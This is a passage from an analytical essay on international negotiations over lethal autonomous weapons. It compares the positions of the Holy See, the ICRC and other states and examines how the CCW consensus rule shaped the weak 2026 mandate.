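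The ICRC has paired this technical work with public appeals. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to conclude negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions by 2026 (UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023)). Guterres had already proposed the deadline that July, and the Holy See still supported it on 24 October 2025 (Holy See (2025)).

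Negotiations had not begun when Spoljaric and Guterres renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of people by machines (ICRC). They still did not ask for a blanket ban (Associated Press, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). The ICRC now wanted a mandate to negotiate in 2027, in effect accepting that states would miss the deadline. Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser, told Løvold that states were preparing draft mandates in response to the appeal. The timing is consistent with his account, but Austria had been asking for such a mandate since 2018.

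| | Legal standing | Preferred rule | Main method | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See | CCW party, UN observer | Ban on systems that target people or risk accidental casualties, regulation of the rest, moratorium meanwhile | Its own statements and papers, papal appeals | Publicity and material for campaigners; no known wording in a GGE text |
| Austria | CCW party, UN member | Binding protocol with prohibitions and regulations | Assembly resolutions, conferences, proposed mandates | Three resolutions, a UN report, consultations in New York |
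| Costa Rica | CCW party, UN member | Binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations | Regional diplomacy, joint drafts | Belén Communiqué, "Protocol VI" |
| ICRC | Not a state, CCW observer | Bans on anti-personnel and unpredictable systems, limits on the rest | Legal drafting, joint appeals | Definition and one prohibition in the GGE's draft close to its proposals |

### Who followed whom on weapons that target people?

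In a working paper of November 2026, the Holy See asked for a ban on LAWS that target people and on those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as Catholic Culture quotes it. The two parts of this proposal probably have different origins.

The first half matches the ban on anti-personnel systems that the ICRC recommended in 2021. In August 2026 the ICRC offered the GGE a finished paragraph that would prohibit LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with those whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC took the quoted wording almost unchanged from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which uses it to define a mine. The Holy See's known proposals before 2026 based their limits on human control and had no separate rule for weapons aimed at people. Judging by the dates, the Holy See probably followed the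 ICRC. But by 2026 many states and campaigners also wanted a ban on targeting people, so the Holy See may have taken the idea from them.

The second half sets a different test from the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons, though the two look similar. Suppose an army uses a radar-homing drone against an air-defence radar on the roof of a block of flats. The drone is thoroughly tested and behaves as expected, and the commander expects the strike to kill one caretaker. The ICRC's two bans would not apply, because the effects are predictable and the target is a radar rather than a person. Its proposed limits on where armed forces may use such weapons could still rule out the attack. On a literal reading, the Holy See's clause would ban the weapon outright.

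Suppose a self-learning interceptor targets unmanned drones over the open sea, and nobody can foresee what it will attack. The ICRC would ban it as unpredictable, but the Holy See's clause might allow it because accidental casualties are unlikely there.

The second half of the Holy See's rule most closely resembles the existing rule on proportionality, which forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian losses that are "excessive" in relation to the military advantage. The Holy See kept the reference to expected losses but left out the word "excessive", which would make its rule much stricter than present law and very hard for armed forces to accept. No ICRC proposal contains this test, so this half is probably the Holy See's own.

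In 2016 the Holy See set out the conditions that the user must know the area and be able to switch off the autonomous mode. These resemble the limits the ICRC recommended in 2021, but there is no evidence that the ICRC took them from the Holy See. The ICRC was itself studying predictability and supervision in the same years.

### Did the Holy See join the pro-treaty groups?

The lists of sponsors suggest that the Holy See usually did not join other delegations' papers. It did not sponsor the 2022 roadmap, the "Protocol VI" paper, or a third paper that year, in which twelve delegations including Costa Rica and Palestine called for a binding instrument (Reaching Critical Will).

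In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 39 parties including itself and with the support of three observer states, that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Austria and Costa Rica but not the Holy See. Brazil said in a paper published by the United Nations that it had drafted the statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. The Holy See was also not among the 44 sponsors of the version sent to the parties that November. Together the two lists name 46 states, the same number that Automated Decision Research counted as supporting negotiations on this text by the end of 2025, so the Holy See had apparently not declared its support separately either.

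In 2026, Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries at the GGE's last session, but it is unclear whether the Holy See was one of them. The Holy See was not among the seven states that proposed a mandate in October. That proposal may be the one the Review Conference numbered CCW/CONF.VII/WP.7. If so, other states could have added their names later, but there is no sign that the Holy See did.

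The Holy See has not explained these absences. It told the General Assembly's members in October 2025 that it "strongly supports" negotiations on a treaty, so it did not object to the goal. It also does not avoid coalitions on principle, since it belonged to the core group that produced the ban on cluster munitions.

### Independence or coalition?

A government that speaks only for itself is harder to dismiss as a member of a camp. The Holy See can also say things that a group of 40 states would never agree on. The 2025 joint statement mentions neither human dignity nor a moratorium, the two things the Holy See cares about most. Signing it might have suggested that the Holy See was satisfied with a text that largely passes over its main concern, and a 45th signature would have made little difference.

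However, a delegation can support a group text and still ask for more. The ICRC called the GGE's draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in the same paper in which it listed what was missing, and the Holy See could have done the same. In 2022, when "Protocol VI" had only eight sponsors, a ninth with embassies in most of the world's capitals would have mattered much more. The Holy See might also have been more persuasive than Costa Rica with Argentina and the Philippines, the two largely Catholic sponsors absent from the 2025 lists, but there is no evidence that it tried to bring them back.

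The coalition's results partly support the case for joining it. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations based on the GGE's text, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This support made it much harder to describe a treaty as a fringe demand, but it did not lead to a mandate to negotiate one.

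The ICRC's record suggests that independence need not limit influence. It signs no group statements and has no vote anywhere, yet parts of the draft closely match what it had proposed. It made precise proposals early and repeated them for years. In August 2026, before the GGE's final session, it told delegations exactly where in the draft to insert each new paragraph. The Holy See submitted its most precise proposal in November, after the GGE had finished its work.

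## Is the consensus rule what stands in the way of a treaty?

The consensus rule explains why the CCW's parties agreed on such a weak mandate in November 2026. But no voting rule could force Russia or the United States to join a treaty, and their refusal is the larger obstacle. The parties adopted a ban on blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, because the main military powers were willing to accept one.

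### Where the rule comes from

Article 8 of the CCW, which covers new protocols, does not contain the word "consensus". If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on a proposed protocol. The conference may then agree on a text "with the full participation of all States represented" and must adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention". This last phrase provides the best legal argument for the consensus rule, because states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980.

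By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 parties in favour of negotiations on the GGE's text, one more than the 65 needed for a majority. They could perhaps have used Article 8 to force a conference, but Russia and the United States would surely have insisted that it adopt any protocol by consensus.

Each Review Conference adopts its own rules of procedure as a separate document. These include procedures such as an appeal against the chair's ruling, which UN bodies normally settle by a vote. On matters of substance, however, the CCW's parties have made a practice of not voting, and in November 2026 they relied on that practice almost entirely. According to the summary of the final document in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the conference failed to adopt its agenda or its rules of procedure but still took its decisions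 by consensus.

### The report of September 2026

Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that on 4 September, the last day of the GGE's final session, diplomats still doubted that the group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition. The group did adopt a report that day, but it gave up much of the content to reach consensus.

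The report's description of LAWS excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike it. A missile that an officer fires at a particular radar station would not count. For weapons that do count, states should keep a responsible human chain of command; responsibility "cannot be transferred" to a machine. States should also set suitable limits on the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and against users trusting the machine too much.

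Most of the text restates general principles. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on any actual prohibitions or restrictions, according to 日本時事新聞. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was still in the summer draft and had wide support, but it was dropped. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (한겨레21, 2026) reported that wording on human control and on protection was also dropped. Human command is a looser requirement than the human control the Holy See wants, since a general can command an operation without judging each attack in it.

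### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on 16 November with three competing plans for the GGE's next mandate. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria and six other states wanted the draft a year earlier. The United States proposed a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

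Russia delayed the start by disputing the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The dispute was mainly about whether and when the European Union could speak, according to Løvold (*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties still discussed autonomous weapons, largely behind closed doors, and a clear majority initially supported Schialer's plan. The table shows the plan's wording through the week, as Løvold reconstructs it (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

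| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
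| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

By two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a political declaration. The last change also removed any commitment to ban or restrict anything. Under the final mandate, the GGE will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the annual meeting of the parties in 2028. It will examine how existing law applies and whether states need to develop that law. It will then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The GGE must also adopt this recommendation by consensus, so a single party can stop it from recommending a protocol.

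### Who objected to what?

Løvold's account is the most detailed, but his newsletter belongs to Lex International, a legal advocacy group that wants a treaty. Other sources confirm the outline. The final document contains the weaker mandate but does not identify who objected, and Julien Thoni, the conference's president, does not name an objector in AFP's report.

Løvold names Russia as the country that held out against both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The Guardian blamed Russian objections too, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Russia's role in the final hours is fairly well established, but the claim that the head of its delegation had no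 instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations rests on corridor talk among delegates.

In his headline, Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and he describes both as gradually weakening the text on Thursday, but he attributes the last two deletions to Russia alone. The best evidence of American opposition is the United States' own working paper, which argued against a binding instrument. A Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces also lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States might have blocked the word "negotiate" if Russia had not, or it might have given way.

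Løvold's conclusion that the two powers "got what they had sought" is only partly right. The United States got its ten days a year, but it had also asked for an explicitly non-binding instrument and five years to work on it. The parties left the legal form open and set a deadline of 2028. The GGE's task also goes a little further than before, from working on "elements" to drafting the instrument itself.

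### The case against consensus

Campaigners had hoped for far more. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set no clear path to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing" and said the technology was "racing ahead", AFP reported. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus principle for what he called an "empty agreement".

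The events of Friday night support their complaint. States that wanted a treaty needed a decision and Russia did not, so each time Russia refused, the majority had to weaken its own proposal or leave without a decision. Under majority voting, Schialer's original plan would probably have passed.

The parties to the CCW adopted Protocol V in 2003, although it deals mostly with clearing up explosives after a war and does not ban any weapon. It therefore goes too far to say that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Bot Mutiny attributes this common criticism to the Guardian.

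The Holy See has also complained about deadlock, but it did not blame the consensus rule. In February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, that it had been "held hostage to a stalemate" for years. He blamed a "diplomacy based on force", which he said was replacing one that "seeks consensus among all parties" (Crux, 2026). Pacho defended consensus as a way of working and wanted governments to return to it in good faith, whereas the campaigners believe the rule itself has failed.

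### The case for keeping the military powers in the room

The United States argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. It says autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly. It prefers a non-binding instrument because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification.

Japan, which has less reason than Russia or the United States to protect an existing arsenal, makes a related argument. In 2024 it told the United Nations that "effective rules" mattered more than binding ones, and that all relevant countries, including those with advanced technology, had to take part. 日本時事新聞 attributes this position to the concern that if Japan joined a protocol that Russia, China and North Korea rejected, it would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

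Existing law may not be enough, because states can disagree about what it requires. It already forbids attacks that nobody can direct at a military target, and in its report the GGE asks states to limit how long a weapon operates. But one army might let a drone search for targets for ten minutes and another for ten days, and each could call its limit suitable. A specific rule would settle such disagreements in advance. If existing law already rules out unpredictable weapons, governments should also lose very little by writing the ban down, yet the GGE could not keep it in the text. Opponents can reply that courts and rivals might read a new clause more broadly than the old law.

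A voluntary text might also not have been much faster than a protocol. Austria's group wanted a draft protocol in 2027. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force less than three years after its adoption, so a protocol adopted in late 2027 might apply from about 2030. The American plan would have produced only a first version of a voluntary text by the end of 2029.

The argument about participation is harder to answer, because if the parties had voted for negotiations and later for a protocol, Russia and the United States could have declined to join. When a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations in October 2026, Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Majority voting would make a treaty much easier to write, but most of the countries whose weapons worry campaigners might well stay outside it.

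### Why consensus worked for lasers

The consensus rule does not always prevent a ban, as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows. It prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids their transfer. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure an eye. Armed forces therefore gave up only one narrow type of weapon, which they had not yet used in battle. China, Russia and the United States all later joined, the United States only in 2009.

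The same Review Conference also dealt with anti-personnel mines, under the same rule and with largely the same delegations. It failed to agree on a ban, and in May 1996 its parties adopted only stricter limits. Many armies had large stocks of mines and considered them useful. The two results must therefore differ mostly because of what governments were prepared to give up. Autonomous weapons resemble mines more closely in this respect, since armed forces already use some and expect to rely on them more.

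Consensus can also protect states that want strong rules. In 2011 the United States and other military powers supported a CCW protocol that would have allowed continued use of many cluster munitions. About 50 states objected because it would have undercut the full ban that others had already agreed on outside the CCW, and the proposal failed. If the GGE produces a very weak text on autonomous weapons in 2028, supporters of a treaty could block it in the same way.

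### Treaties made elsewhere

Three later weapons bans came from outside the consensus forums, and the Holy See joined all of them early.

| Treaty | How states adopted it | The Holy See's part |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | In a separate process after the CCW failed to agree on a ban | Signed in December 1997 and ratified in February 1998, among the forty ratifications that brought the treaty into force |
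| Cluster munitions, 2008 | In the separate Oslo Process | Member of the core group; signed and ratified on 3 December 2008 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | By 122 votes to 1 at a UN conference, with one abstention | Voted in favour; signed and ratified on 20 September 2017, the first day possible |

The conference that produced the nuclear ban treaty is the closest model for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly. The Assembly convened it by majority vote, and the nuclear powers did not attend. The Holy See voted on the treaty at the conference, although it has no vote in the Assembly.

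These treaties set a standard for the states that join, and their supporters hope they will also shame the others into restraint. The results have been mixed. China, Russia and the United States have signed neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the mine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the treaty on cluster munitions, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. All five countries border Russia, which never accepted either ban. Their withdrawal is the best evidence for the Japanese argument, because a government that feels threatened may not keep to limits its most dangerous neighbour rejects. But the great majority of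 members have stayed.

The Holy See has defended both treaties. Independent Catholic News (2025) reported that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero appealed to governments in Geneva before the withdrawals took effect. In October 2026 Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer in New York, warned that the withdrawals "threaten decades of progress". Neither the appeals nor their Catholic heritage kept Poland and Lithuania from withdrawing.

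### What the Holy See did with its own veto

As a full party, the Holy See could have blocked the November 2026 mandate, but there is no report that it objected at any stage. It had just asked for a moratorium and a binding treaty in its working paper, and the mandate it accepted provided for neither.

Blocking the mandate would have had one possible advantage. The GGE's work would have lapsed, giving states that wanted a treaty a strong reason to start negotiations elsewhere at once. They now have to decide whether to wait for the GGE's report in 2028. Løvold argues that they should go elsewhere. However, a veto by the Holy See would have ended the only talks on a legal instrument that include Russia and the United States, and it would have let both blame the Vatican for the failure. No other supporter of a treaty blocked the decision either. Thoni's government in Switzerland called the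 mandate a significant step forward, and tired negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026).

The Holy See has not publicly called for moving the talks out of the CCW. In its October 2025 statement, it supported the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty without insisting on a particular forum. Its record suggests that it would join negotiations elsewhere if other states began them. It has already accepted that a treaty on nuclear weapons can be worth having without the states that own them. It has urged every state to join the nuclear ban, and in a statement to the United Nations it called that treaty a "beacon of hope" amid the "unfortunate stalemate" at the older Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which also works by consensus.
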